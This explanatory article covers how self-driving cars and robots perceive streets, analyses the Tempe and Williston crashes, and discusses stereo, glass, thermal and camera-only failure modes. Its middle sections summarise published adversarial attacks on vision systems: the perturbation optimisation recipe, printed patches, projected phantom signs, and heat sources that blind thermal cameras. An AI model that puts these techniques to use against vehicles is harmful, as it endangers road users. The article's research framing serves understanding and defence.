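# Machine vision in places built for people: improve the machine or adapt the surroundings

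## How machines see places built for people

Machine vision is software that uses data from cameras or other sensors to identify what is present and where. Driver-assistance systems use it to find lanes, signs and pedestrians. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and many drones depend on it to navigate safely. Most machine vision now uses neural networks, programs that learn a task from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, so nobody writes a rule for what a stop sign looks like.

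Cameras and neural networks now have to work from visual cues that engineers had already chosen for people. A stop sign, for example, has a colour, a shape and a height that a driver can pick out at a glance. The layout of a road also gives drivers cues. In 1995 the psychologist Jan Theeuwes and a co-author proposed the "self-explaining road", whose layout alone leads drivers to behave safely. Road authorities around the world took up the idea, as Theeuwes recounts in *Self-explaining roads* (2021). Drivers find it hard to keep to 80 km/h on a wide four-lane road with smooth asphalt, for instance, because it looks like a motorway.

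### From a stop sign to the brakes

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), divides the cars' software into perception, planning and control. Perception identifies what is around the car, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so an early mistake can carry through to control.

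When a car approaches a stop sign at the end of a residential street, light from the sun or the headlights bounces off the sign, passes through a lens behind the windscreen and lands on a sensor, which records colour and brightness as a grid of numbers. On an eight-megapixel camera with a wide lens, a sign 75 centimetres across and 100 metres away is roughly a dozen pixels wide. Darkness, glare, rain, a dirty windscreen or a branch can obscure even that much detail. Software then filters the image, lines it up in time with the other sensors and corrects for the camera's position and angle on the car. If that calibration has drifted, every later stage works with a slightly wrong position for the sign.

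The next step is detection, in which a neural network processes the image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The system drops boxes that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but makes the car miss more real signs. Choosing the label is called classification, and an error here can label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Some networks, of which the YOLO family is the best known, find and label objects in a single pass. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick out promising regions and then label each one, which takes longer.

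A single frame is weak evidence, so the software tracks the sign from one frame to the next, which compensates when the detector misses it for a frame or two. Tracking can also fail by losing the sign or by joining detections of two different objects into one. Ordinary tracking holds a result for about three seconds or less. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models on sale in the United States and found evidence of a more durable design, which they call spatial memorisation. In this design, once the car has detected a sign, it treats the sign as present until it has driven past, even if the detector misses it in later frames. This prevents the car from losing a correct detection, but it also makes a false one last until the car has passed the sign's supposed location.

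The planner picks a stopping point using the tracked sign, the car's own position, a forecast of what other road users will do and, often, a stored map. If perception placed the sign ten metres too far away, a planner that relies on that distance will aim to stop ten metres past the right point. An outdated map or a poor forecast adds error even when perception is right. Finally, the control module applies the brakes, and it can do so too late or too hard.

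*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that a planner cannot reliably avoid an obstacle that perception missed or put in the wrong place, unless it drives so cautiously that it drives badly. But many perception errors are harmless, so an error rate alone doesn't measure danger well. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) graded errors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, by how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of them. On the braking measure, 70 to 84 per cent of the missed objects fell in the safe class. Every system it compared also had several hundred misses in the most urgent class, though that count is an upper bound, because the method ignores lanes and counts oncoming cars that would have passed harmlessly.

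### What the sensors measure

Cameras are inexpensive and capture colour and fine detail, but they do poorly in low light. A stereo camera is a pair of cameras a known distance apart, and software computes depth from how far each point shifts sideways between the two images. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. It builds a three-dimensional cloud of points by day or night, but heavy rain, fog and snow degrade it. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in bad weather, but its picture is coarse.

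Manufacturers disagree about how many sensors a car needs. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list eight to eleven outside cameras and no lidar for Tesla, against 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation driverless system. If a car has several kinds of sensor, its software has to fuse their data. Early fusion merges the raw data before recognition, so a fault in one sensor's data can affect the combined data. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately and then compares the results, which makes disagreements easier to spot. Extra sensors help less with signs than with obstacles, because only the cameras can detect a sign's colour.

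Robots and drones often carry simpler equipment. Many rely heavily on satellite positioning and motion sensors, or on how the image shifts as the machine moves, so Khan and colleagues leave them out of their survey.

### Who is watching the road

What a misread sign costs also depends on whether a person is supervising. Carmakers and regulators use a scale of automation from Level 0 to Level 5. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, separates Level 2 driver assistance from the automated driving systems of Levels 3 to 5. Level 2 combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring to assist a human driver, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry body, puts it, whereas an automated driving system takes over the driving task. With driver assistance, a person is supposed to notice the stop sign that the camera missed. In driverless operation nobody in the car has that job. (Level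 3 sits awkwardly in between, because a person must be ready to take over on request.)

Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators pay poor attention to boring tasks. After briefly watching automation work well, people start to trust it too much and react more slowly when it fails.

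Developers also limit where a system may drive. Its operational design domain is the stated set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. For the test cars that Uber ran in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the domain covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. One of those cars killed a pedestrian that March while driving well within its domain. In its report, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traces second by second how errors at several stages combined.

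A self-driving Uber car hit a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Using lidar data, the software then labelled her "other", then "vehicle", switched between the two several times, and then labelled her "bicycle". Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a stationary object, or as traffic moving along the next lane, and failed to predict that she would cross. It did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping required harder braking than the design allowed, and Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response because it was worried about false alarms.

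A rough calculation from the braking limits in the report suggests that a car at 44 mph could have stopped in just over 40 metres, a distance it covers in about two seconds at that speed. The radar had detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before the car would have had to start braking. So the sensors detected her early enough, and the failure was in labelling, tracking, prediction and the rule for braking. The NTSB named the supervising operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

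### How a driver reads the same street

A human driver looks much less than the pipeline does and guesses much more. Because drivers know what signs are for, someone who sees a minor road meet a busy one expects a stop or give-way sign there, and may slow down even if a hedge hides it. *What controls attention in natural environments?* (2001) reports an experiment in which people drove through a virtual environment where stop signs were visible for only limited periods. How well they detected the signs depended heavily on their instructions and on the surroundings, which suggests that drivers see signs largely because they look for them in likely places.

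Expectations can also mislead drivers. In an experiment that Theeuwes describes, experienced drivers searched pictures of road scenes for a cyclist, a sign or a pedestrian. They were faster and more accurate when the object was where it belonged. When it was out of place, as with a pedestrian in the middle of the street away from the zebra crossing, they often answered that it was absent. In another study he cites, people drove one simulated route 24 times over four days and then failed to notice that an important sign had changed. Human vision is therefore a useful but imperfect standard for machines, and the Tempe pedestrian was in the kind of place where people are worst at spotting pedestrians.

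### Unfamiliar scenes and altered ones

A neural network's ability to recognize signs comes entirely from its training. It tends to do well on new images that resemble the training images, and it can do much worse on others. A difference between the scenes a system was trained on and those it encounters in use is called distribution shift. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drone that has learned to find its landing pad and then approaches from an odd angle, or through snow or smoke. Even slight rotations of an image lower the accuracy of strong classifiers. More varied training data reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and developers cannot anticipate every condition.

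Distribution shift happens without anyone intending it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it, often while people still read it correctly. Salman and colleagues write the standard recipe as an optimisation problem:

δ_adv = arg max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ in Δ

Here x is the original image, say of a stop sign, y is the correct label, f is the model and δ is the change to the image, called the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. With a common choice of loss, a model that gives "stop sign" a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of about 0.01, and one that gives it 1 per cent has a loss of about 4.6. Δ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, for example those that alter each pixel only a little. The formula finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest.

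Finding it takes the same calculus that trains the network. Training holds the images fixed and nudges the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, nudges the pixels to raise it, trims the result back into Δ and repeats. A few rounds can be enough to change a model's answer completely. (The same search feeds adversarial training, in which a model learns from such altered inputs with the correct labels attached.)

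An attacker on a real street cannot edit the pixels inside someone else's camera, but can use an adversarial patch, which is an adversarial example confined to a printed area such as a sticker on a sign. Δ then allows any change inside the sticker and none outside it, and the attacker searches over many positions and viewing angles so that one print works from most of them. The formula also assumes access to the model's weights. Carmakers keep theirs secret, so Wang and colleagues consider the realistic attack to be one designed on a public model and then tried on the car.

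### Four causes of error

The same wrong output can have quite different origins, and the remedy depends on which one is at work:

- The sensor received too little information. Fog leaves only a grey smudge where the stop sign stands.
- The scene is ambiguous. A sign at a forked junction faces halfway between two lanes, and the image does not settle which lane has to stop.
- The model relied on an unreliable cue. A detector that learned its stop signs from pictures of street corners misses one in the middle of a car park.
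- Someone altered the scene on purpose. A sticker makes the detector miss a sign that every driver can read.

A single incident can involve both poor visibility and a classification error. In the Tempe crash, the camera had too little light to show the woman until about two seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the system also failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. A better lamp or sensor would have helped with the darkness but not with the classification error.

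After that crash, Uber rewrote its software to keep an object's history when its label changes. The city of Tempe tore out a decorative brick path on the median that looked like a walkway, replaced it with rocks and added signs against crossing. The city did this for the sake of pedestrians, but in principle an owner can also alter a place so that machines read it better.

When a machine misreads a place that people read well, should the machine or the place change? Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, make it the machine's job to improve. They used data from about 2,000 people to estimate how much frost, blur or noise can be added to an image of a car before people become worse at recognizing it, and they require a vision system to remain reliable over the same range. Salman and colleagues start with a drone operator, who owns the landing pad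 as well as the drone and can repaint the pad. But a carmaker does not own the stop sign, and a city that does must keep it legible for everyone else.

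## Ordinary streets and buildings that mislead machines

Railings, glass doors and posters can cause errors in machine vision even when nobody has tampered with them. A stereo camera facing a railing is the easiest case to analyse, because the size of the error follows from simple geometry.

### Fences, gratings and other repeated patterns

To measure the sideways shift between its two images, a stereo camera has to match them point by point. Software picks a point in the left image and searches for it along the same row of the right image. The shift, in pixels, is called the disparity, and similar triangles turn it into a distance:

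depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

The baseline is the distance between the two cameras, and the focal length determines how large things appear in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 metres, a point 10 metres away has a disparity, or shift between the two images, of 1,000 × 0.3 / 10, or 30 pixels. Disparity shrinks with distance, so precision worsens with the square of the distance, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. At 50 metres the disparity is only 6 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance to 43 or 60 metres.

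A repeated pattern can cause much larger errors. To find a match, the software gives every candidate disparity a cost, which is low when the small area around the point in the left image resembles the area at that shift in the right image. It then picks the candidate with the lowest cost. On a railing, every bar resembles its neighbours. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write the problem as

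C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), for any whole number n

where C(x, d) is the cost of matching pixel x at disparity d, and s is the period of the pattern, meaning the number of pixels from one bar to the next. Suppose the railing stands 10 metres away and its bars are 10 pixels apart. The true disparity is 30, but 40 and 20 match almost equally well, and they correspond to 7.5 metres and 15 metres.

Bars 10 pixels apart at that distance are 10 centimetres apart in the world, which is ordinary for a railing. If p is the real spacing of the bars and B is the baseline, then matching a bar n places away changes a true depth z into

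z × B / (B + np)

assuming that the railing faces the cameras squarely. The error is therefore a fixed proportion of the distance. A slip of one bar makes this railing appear 25 per cent nearer or 50 per cent farther away at any range. A slip of three bars in the far direction gives a disparity of zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance. Because the proportion holds as the car approaches, the false railing need not jump about from frame to frame, and tracking alone may not expose it. It does approach at the wrong speed, though. If a car travels at 10 metres per second and its software places the railing at 1.5 times the true distance, the railing seems to approach at 15 metres per second. Software that compared this figure with the car's own speed could catch the mistake.

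The size of the possible error depends heavily on the pattern's spacing. For a fine mesh with wires a centimetre apart, the rival answers are 9.7 and 10.3 metres, which are close enough that the error would affect few planners. Posts a metre apart produce no farther rival, because that would require a negative disparity, but they do produce a nearer one at 2.3 metres.

Blank surfaces are also hard for stereo cameras, but for a different reason. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) points out that all the candidate matches on a plain white wall are equally poor, whereas a repeated pattern produces several that look good. Of the four causes of error, the wall is an example of too little information and the railing is an example of ambiguity. Ambiguity is arguably more dangerous, because the matching scores on a railing can look good even when the match is wrong.

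People, like stereo matching programs, can mismatch repeating patterns. If someone looks at wallpaper with a repeating motif and crosses their eyes slightly, each eye can fix on a different copy of the motif, and the wall then appears nearer than it is. If their eyes diverge instead, it appears farther away. The physicist David Brewster described this "wallpaper illusion" in the 1840s. It takes some effort to produce because the edges of the wall, the furniture and the viewer's own movements all give cues to the wall's true distance. A basic stereo matcher compares small areas of the image and does not use these cues.

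One standard check is to run the search from the left image to the right and again from right to left, and to discard any pixel where the answers disagree. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this check rejected 1,440 of 10,000 pixels, mostly where a nearer object hid part of the scene from one camera. The check works less well on a railing, because both searches can settle on the same wrong bar. A more useful safeguard is to reject a pixel when no single match is clearly best, as a matcher in the widely used vision library OpenCV does. But this leaves a hole in the depth map where the railing stands. A planner that treats holes as open space may steer the machine into the railing, and one that treats them as obstacles will make it brake for every hole.

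Neural networks handle the matching differently. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) divide the usual design into four stages. The network extracts features from both images, computes a cost for every pixel at every disparity, refines those costs using the surrounding area, and finally turns them into probabilities and averages them. The refinement helps with railings, because the end of the railing or a tree beside it can show which match is right. But the averaging can produce a wrong distance. If the network gives half the probability to a disparity of 30 and half to 20, the average is 25, which puts the railing at 12 metres, a distance neither match supports.

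### How much repetition it takes

A University of Florida group led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found that simple visual patterns could mislead every kind of stereo system it tested, including several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). In one experiment, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system of the vehicle behind then measured part of that car as closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. A small pattern could do this if it was in the right place. Rampazzi notes that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause such errors without an attacker, and that sudden hard braking endangers the vehicles behind.

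The group is due to present the study in November 2026 at ACM CCS, a computer security conference. The university's announcement gives no error rates and does not name the sensors or models. The announcement is good evidence that different designs share the weakness, but it does not show how often an ordinary fence leads to a serious error.

Repetition alone is not always enough, as Xing and colleagues found. They added patches to street images from KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, and measured the effect on RAFT-Stereo, a well-known stereo network. With a patch that merely repeated a texture, the network put a surface 7 metres away at 7.1 metres. The results changed when the researchers left regular gaps between the copies:

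| Patch design | Estimated distance (true distance 7 m) |
|---|---|
| Repeated texture, no gaps | 7.1 m |
| Horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| Vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Grid of both | 14.1 m |

The vertical gaps probably matter more because the search for a match runs sideways, and a pattern that repeats only up and down produces no competing matches along the row. The errors grew at longer range, where the network estimated the distance to a grid patch 23 metres away as more than 40 metres. The effect was weak when the patch was close to the camera, so the researchers then optimised the gaps and texture together. The resulting patch also worked in the real world against the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

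The pattern's small size is one likely reason plain repetition had so little effect here, even though the Florida group found repeated patterns to be a general weakness. The road and cars around a small patch match in only one way, so the network's refinement stage can use them to correct the estimate inside it. When a fence stretches across the image, the network has far less of this context to use. The other reason is sharpness. Liu and colleagues searched about 44,000 possible patterns, built from nine visual attributes such as colour, blur and orientation, for those that most disturbed nine stereo networks. The most effective ones all combined repeated blocks, many gaps and crisp texture, and changing any of these noticeably weakened the effect. Even in poor light, such patterns could make a network misjudge more than 40 per cent of the pixels inside the patch.

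A railing is a row of repeated bars and gaps with hard edges, and black and white stripes form a similar pattern, so the two sets of results are compatible. But both patch studies used patterns that researchers had selected for their effect, and neither measured how often real fences have that effect.

The Florida group's repairs try to address the cause. For conventional algorithms, the researchers wrote software that recognises a repeated pattern and stops the system from choosing a wrong depth. For AI models, they changed how the models respond to such patterns. They tested both repairs in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test site. Rampazzi contrasts this approach with simply adding more examples of awkward patterns to the training data.

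More training data has helped somewhat, though. Wen, Gallo and Birchfield (2025), in *FoundationStereo*, trained a network on a million synthetic image pairs and report good depth estimates for blank, reflective and translucent objects in kinds of scene it had not trained on. *CogStereo* (2025) disputes the extent of this success, reporting large errors by the same network in complex scenes, although its developers are promoting a competing design. Their network adds information from a model that estimates depth from a single image. Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *Stereo Anywhere*. Estimating a railing's depth from a single image involves no matching between views, so its repeated bars cannot be mismatched, and perspective and surroundings indicate roughly how far away it is. People use similar cues to resist the wallpaper illusion.

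### Glass, mirrors and shiny surfaces

Glass walls can mislead robots that work in offices. A camera facing a glass-walled meeting room records the tables and chairs inside as if the glass weren't there, because the pane has almost no texture of its own. Reflections do appear on it, but they change as the robot moves. Lidar has a different problem, as TecnoAndroid's *PolarDepth* explains. Part of each laser pulse passes through the pane and bounces off the furniture behind it, while another part reflects off the glass at an angle and never returns. The proportions depend on the angle and the material, so the same wall can appear solid from one position and open from another.

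A clean pane mostly gives sensors too little information, whereas a mirror gives them plenty of information about a room that isn't there. If a lidar pulse travels 3 metres to a mirror and then another 2 metres to a box, the lidar will place the box 5 metres away in the pulse's original direction, behind the wall. A stereo camera will place it there too, because the light enters both lenses as it would from a real box in that spot. Comparing two sensors usually helps to catch an error, but here both are wrong in the same way. Only something outside the reflection, such as the mirror's frame or the floor plan, can resolve the ambiguity.

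Better sensing can recover some of the missing information about glass. In 2017, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney used the strength of the returning laser light to recognise panes and built the method into a robot's mapping software. In trials in two office buildings, they reported finding about 95 per cent of the panes with no false positives. Naitri Rajyaguru and colleagues at the University of Maryland more recently tried polarisation, the orientation of light waves, which changes when light reflects off a surface. Their system, PolarDepth, makes one depth estimate from an ordinary colour image and another from polarisation data, then gives more weight at each pixel to whichever seems more reliable. In tests on real and synthetic scenes with glass, it estimated distance and the camera's motion better than methods that use colour images alone. TecnoAndroid notes that these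 tests do not show that a robot using PolarDepth would stop colliding with glass.

A robot that passes hundreds of glass panes a day and misses one in twenty will miss at least ten a day. People also walk into clean glass, so many building codes require visible markings on large panes. These markings also give a camera some texture to match.

Shiny opaque surfaces also cause trouble. 3D sensors can fail when a scene passes from a dull wall to a polished bumper, as Infobae's *Desarrollan nueva detección 3D para que los coches autónomos vean mejor* (2026) reports. Engineers can measure shiny objects accurately with deflectometry, in which they display a pattern on a screen and work out an object's shape from how its surface distorts the reflection. Carmakers have built tunnels lined with screens that work well for inspecting freshly painted car bodies this way, but lining streets with screens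 isn't feasible.

Florian Willomitzer's group at the University of Arizona has tried to do without the tunnel. Its system scans a room with a laser, separates the matt surfaces from the mirror-like ones, and uses the matt surfaces as a virtual screen. Its event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they can follow fast movement. The group has tracked moving objects with mixed surfaces, but so far only with a laboratory prototype.

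### Pictures that a machine takes for real things

A photograph of a stop sign on a billboard has the right colours, shape and lettering. It differs from a real stop sign in its position, surroundings and often its size, and drivers ignore it because they know what billboards are for. A detector that has learned only what a stop sign looks like can mistake it for a real one. This error comes from relying on an unreliable cue, the third cause in the list.

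Ben Nassi and colleagues made the problem well known in 2020 with *Phantom of the ADAS*. They projected images of people and road signs onto roads and other surfaces, and inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, reacted to such images as if they were real. As a safeguard, the researchers proposed four small networks that separately examine an object's surroundings, surface, brightness and depth. Gupta and Passerone describe later work on the same kind of attack, in which displays showing false pedestrians or speed limits could make a car brake hard or speed up. These were deliberate attacks, but an advertiser could display the same picture without meaning to mislead a car.

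In March 2025 the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober built a foam wall across a road and covered it with an image of the road beyond. A Tesla Model Y using Autopilot drove through it, while a car with lidar stopped. Critics pointed out that Rober had used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, and that Autopilot appeared to switch off just before impact. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y did not respond to the wall, so he had to brake, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped.

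Video makers did only a handful of these runs, with different cars and software, so the results can't establish a failure rate. The newer car's success suggests that cameras can collect enough information to detect such a wall. All the points on a flat wall facing the car are at about the same distance, so its picture just grows as the car gets closer, whereas on a real road the nearby surface sweeps past much faster than the horizon. The difference would also show up in images from two cameras. With the focal length and baseline used above, everything on a wall 30 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels, while the horizon of a real road has a disparity close to zero. The images from cars that drove into the wall, or would have, contained the evidence, but the software failed to use it. Lidar makes the task much easier because it measures the distance to the wall directly, and the paint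 hardly affects the measurement.

### Sun, darkness and heat

Low sun, fog and darkness are more common than painted walls, and they often prevent a camera from recording the information a machine needs. Direct sunlight can saturate the camera's pixels, which then record the same maximum value whatever is in front of them. Fog scatters light from everything in view and reduces contrast. Wear has a similar effect on lane markings, leaving the paint and the road close in brightness. Training cannot restore details that the sensor never recorded, although a network can learn to guess from what remains.

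Light can also alter a scene without hiding it. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed limit sign, and a classifier then read it as 80 km/h. Other researchers have caused errors with shadows. Windows and trees throw similar patches of light and shade onto signs every day, though rarely in the spot most likely to cause an error.

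Cameras that rely on ambient light are particularly weak at night when contrast is low. Elon Musk has acknowledged that Tesla's system has difficulty with small, dark animals on grey asphalt, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. Lidar and radar do not depend on ambient light.

Thermal cameras seem to offer only a partial way round the problem. They record heat rather than visible light and work at night and in fog, and companies such as Zoox and Nuro have added them to their vehicles. But Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, found that ordinary heat can cause errors in thermal cameras much as glare does in normal ones. They tested three cameras and identified weaknesses in how they turn heat into an image.

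The most relevant weakness for ordinary streets is in equalisation. An automotive thermal sensor typically records about 16,000 levels of intensity or more, which software compresses into the 256 grey levels that a detector uses. A common method, plateau equalisation, counts the pixels at each level, caps the most crowded levels and shares out the excess, so that a large area of similar temperature does not take up most of the contrast. In a street where buildings, cars and trees all have different temperatures, no level may be crowded enough to reach the cap. The method then reduces to a plain linear mapping, which loses detail.

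A hot object makes this worse by stretching the range that the 256 levels must cover. In a simplified example, a pedestrian appears 3 degrees warmer than the background. If the scene spans 30 degrees, a linear mapping separates the two by about 25 grey levels. If a heat lamp stretches the span to 150 degrees, only about five levels separate them, and the pedestrian becomes hard to distinguish from the background.

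This flaw reduced pedestrian detection by up to 50 per cent on mean average precision, a standard score that counts both missed objects and false ones. The drop was 45 per cent for models that combine thermal and normal images, so adding a second sensor gave little protection. Because the sensor had recorded the pedestrian's heat and the processing then discarded most of the difference, this failure is easier to repair than one caused by fog. The researchers' correction cut the loss from 50 per cent to 4 per cent.

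Calibration is another weakness. Thermal sensors drift, so the camera corrects itself every two to five minutes. If a hot object stays in view during a correction, for example while a car waits at traffic lights, a ghost of it can appear in the image minutes later. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also found that stray heat reflected within the lens can create false shapes. In driving tests of attacks at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed real pedestrians in up to 100 per cent of attempts, and false obstacles appeared in up to 91 per cent. The researchers had placed the heat sources and, for the false obstacles, shaped them. The conditions for the equalisation flaw arise naturally in common street scenes, but the researchers did not measure how often the errors occur in normal traffic.

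### What investigators found in real crashes

In May 2016 near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car did not brake and passed under the trailer, killing the driver. Tesla attributed the failure to the trailer's white side against a bright sky, which would be a case of too little contrast. The NTSB's investigation put more weight on the system's design. Its developers had not designed it to identify a vehicle crossing the car's path, and it did not identify the lorry. Musk said at the time that the radar ignored objects resembling overhead signs, to prevent false braking. So even if the cameras had too little contrast to detect the trailer, a rule for preventing false alarms also hindered braking, as one did two years later in Uber's crash in Tempe.

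The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause of the Williston crash. It added that Autopilot's design had let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods. He was also using the system on a road with cross traffic, for which it was unsuited. A better camera would not have fixed any of these problems. In Tempe too, the NTSB put the main blame on an inattentive operator. The software's delay there came from repeated misclassification and the programmed pause, not from the darkness.

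In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million vehicles after four reported crashes in conditions that the agency said reduced visibility, such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, a car killed a pedestrian. The agency asked whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, as well as whether the cameras could detect an obstacle. A car whose camera performs badly in fog can still be safe if it slows down or hands over control.

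Waymo's driverless cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they have still hit stationary objects. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA had observed that some of the objects in its inquiry were clearly visible and that a competent driver would avoid them. A chain across a car park entrance is hard for most sensors to detect. With the example camera above, a chain a centimetre thick is only a third of a pixel wide at 30 metres, and many lidar pulses pass above or below it. Its repeating links also make stereo matching difficult. A lack of sensor information plausibly explains the collisions with chains, but it is a less plausible explanation for hitting a solid gate, where the error may lie in classification or planning.

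Another Waymo recall shows that a car can detect an object correctly and still hit it. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it struck a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The poles there stood at road level, with no kerb to separate them from the road. According to the recall, which covered 672 vehicles, the software had assigned the pole a low damage score, so the planner did not give enough weight to avoiding it. Waymo corrected the scoring and added the hard edge of the road to its maps.

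## The case for improving the machine

After one of its cars hit the utility pole in Phoenix, Waymo changed its software and maps and left the alley as it was. People who want machines to do the adapting would handle most errors that way. They point out that streets and buildings already work for human eyes, and they argue that nobody can redesign most of what a machine has to avoid. Even if a city fitted every junction with a machine-readable sign, a child could still run out between two parked cars, and deer and fallen loads would carry no special marking. A machine that relies on prepared surroundings will also fail where the preparation stops, such as at the city limits, or where snow covers it.

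These premises are strongest for public roads and weaker for a warehouse, where one owner controls both the robots and the building and can keep other people out. They also allow for prepared surroundings as an extra help, as long as the machine stays safe without them.

In *Correction to article*, an early response to a news story about a home-built self-driving car, Tesla said that a system may work as a demonstration on a known stretch of road but then take enormous resources to debug over millions of miles of different roads. It added that getting a learning system to be 99 per cent correct is fairly easy, but getting it to the necessary 99.9999 per cent is vastly harder. A car that has to identify 1,000 objects an hour would make ten mistakes an hour at the lower figure and one every 1,000 hours at the higher.

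### Cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, thinks cameras are enough. "Humans drive with two eyes. A biological neural net," he says (quoted in AI Magazine, 2025), and he concludes that eight cameras and an artificial network should do dramatically better. The company has kept this position. In April 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its Autopilot programme, posted a video captioned "The advantage of having eyes all around", according to Basenor's *Tesla's Vision-Only FSD Bet* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells Tesla products.

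Tesla's cars used to carry radar as well. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that version 9 of the Full Self-Driving software stopped using it. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, explained why in a talk that InsideEVs summarises. Radar usually measures distance and speed well, but it has poor vertical resolution, so a manhole cover or an overpass can produce a false reading and make the car brake unnecessarily.

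Musk has since extended the complaint to lidar. In August 2025 he wrote that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025). He asked which one wins if those sensors disagree with the cameras, and added that this conflict was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

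Musk's comparison with human eyes shows that light from the scene is enough information for driving if a human brain processes it. His argument also needs a present-day network to be able to extract the same information, which the comparison doesn't show. Reza Hoseinnezhad, an engineer who calls the camera-only approach fundamentally flawed, makes this objection in RMIT's *Tesla under US road safety investigation ahead of 2026 fully driverless vehicles*. He stresses the brain's skill at transfer learning, or applying what it learned in one setting to another. EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* adds that people move their heads, remember, reason about context and can stop when they are unsure. The older Tesla's failure to respond to the painted wall fits this objection well.

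### Several sensors with different weaknesses

For nearly two decades, most developers agreed that a self-driving car needed cameras, lidar and radar, because each could compensate for the others' weaknesses. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* dates Tesla's break with this consensus to 2016. Waymo still builds its cars with all three types of sensor.

Musk's question has a standard answer when two sensors disagree about a number. The software weights each measurement by its precision:

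z = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two distance estimates, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. Suppose a camera puts the car ahead at 46 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and radar puts it at 50 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. The radar gets 16 times the camera's weight, and the combined estimate is 49.8 metres. Including the less accurate camera makes the typical error slightly smaller than the radar's alone.

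The formula assumes that both sensors have measured the same object. It can't help when radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, which is the problem Karpathy described. The developer then needs a rule for when to brake. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 100, lidar misses one in 50, and the misses are unrelated, a car that brakes when either sensor detects someone will miss one in 5,000, but it will also brake for either sensor's false alarms. A car that brakes only when both detect someone will have few false alarms but will miss about three pedestrians in 100.

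Musk is right that a second sensor forces a choice when the two disagree, but wrong that it must reduce safety. Developers can measure how often each sensor misses obstacles or raises false alarms and use those rates to decide which to trust, or they can have the car slow down until the sensors agree. Developers of camera-only cars make a similar choice when they set the detection threshold, but with less information.

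A stronger reason for doubt is that the one-in-5,000 figure depends on the misses being unrelated. Darkness affects cameras but not lidar, so the pair works well at night. But a mirror misleads both at once, and a hot lamp degraded detectors that combined thermal and ordinary images almost as badly as those that used thermal images alone.

### Robots that see as people do

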